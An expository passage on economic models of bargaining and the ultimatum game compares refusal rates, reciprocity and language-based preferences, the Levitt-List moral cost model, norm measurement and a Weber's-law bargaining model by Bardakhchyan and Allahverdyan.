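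| Proposer's other option | Refusals of 8/2 | Offer minus midpoint | Deliberateness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −3 | ε |
| None | 18% | 0 | ε |
| 10/0 | 9% | +1 | ε |

The midpoint rule wrongly predicts the most refusals when the other option is 2/8, and it can't explain why anybody refuses when the proposer has no choice. The deliberateness factor correctly predicts the most refusals when the other option is 5/5, but it predicts equal refusal rates in the other three versions. Both still improve on a penalty on unequal outcomes alone, which predicts the same refusal rate in all four.

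Reciprocity models are harder to use than a penalty on unequal outcomes because they require assumptions about each side's beliefs as well as its preferences. How kind an offer is depends on what the proposer expected the responder to do. The same game can then have several outcomes, including some in which each side is unkind because it expects unkindness from the other. A more basic problem is that the Nash solution chooses among final divisions without specifying who proposed them, so there is no offer to judge as kind or unkind. A reciprocity model needs an explicit procedure, such as the ultimatum game or alternating offers.

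*Language-based preferences* go further by letting utility depend on how the choices are described. Capraro and colleagues report an ultimatum experiment by Kimmo Eriksson and others in which responders turned down offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money was the same, so no single value of α fits both versions. The difference in rejections followed what people thought was morally right. In a negotiation, a counterpart who refuses a "pay cut" might accept the same figures as a "contribution to the rescue plan".

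In 2007, Steven Levitt and John List proposed a model that adds a moral cost or benefit to the utility of money. The moral part depends on the harm to others, the prevailing norms and whether anybody is watching. Capraro and colleagues point out that the model as written does not fit the ultimatum game, because it assumes that a person who takes more money leaves others with less, whereas refusing an offer reduces both people's payoffs. They consider this a minor problem that a slightly more general formula would solve.

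Measuring the norm is harder. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber paid people to guess how socially appropriate others would find each action, and used the answers to explain how much people give in the dictator game. In another study that Capraro and colleagues cite, 92% of proposers and 72% of responders in the ultimatum game said that offering half was morally right. Such answers can help predict behaviour, but researchers have to collect them again for each new situation and wording. Fehr-Schmidt utility requires only the two payoffs and two numbers per person.

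In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) drop the comparison between the parties. Weber's law is a finding from the psychology of perception that people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain fraction of what they started with. In their model, each party tolerates a concession up to a fixed fraction of its utility, k₁ for party 1 and k₂ for party 2. When these fractions are small, the result approaches the weighted Nash solution with w = k₂/(k₁ + k₂), so a party that tolerates only half as large a concession as the other gets two thirds of the $100. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that a version of the model can reproduce several features of ultimatum experiments without assuming envy. It needs only one number per person, but it cannot account for the effects of intentions or wording without further assumptions.
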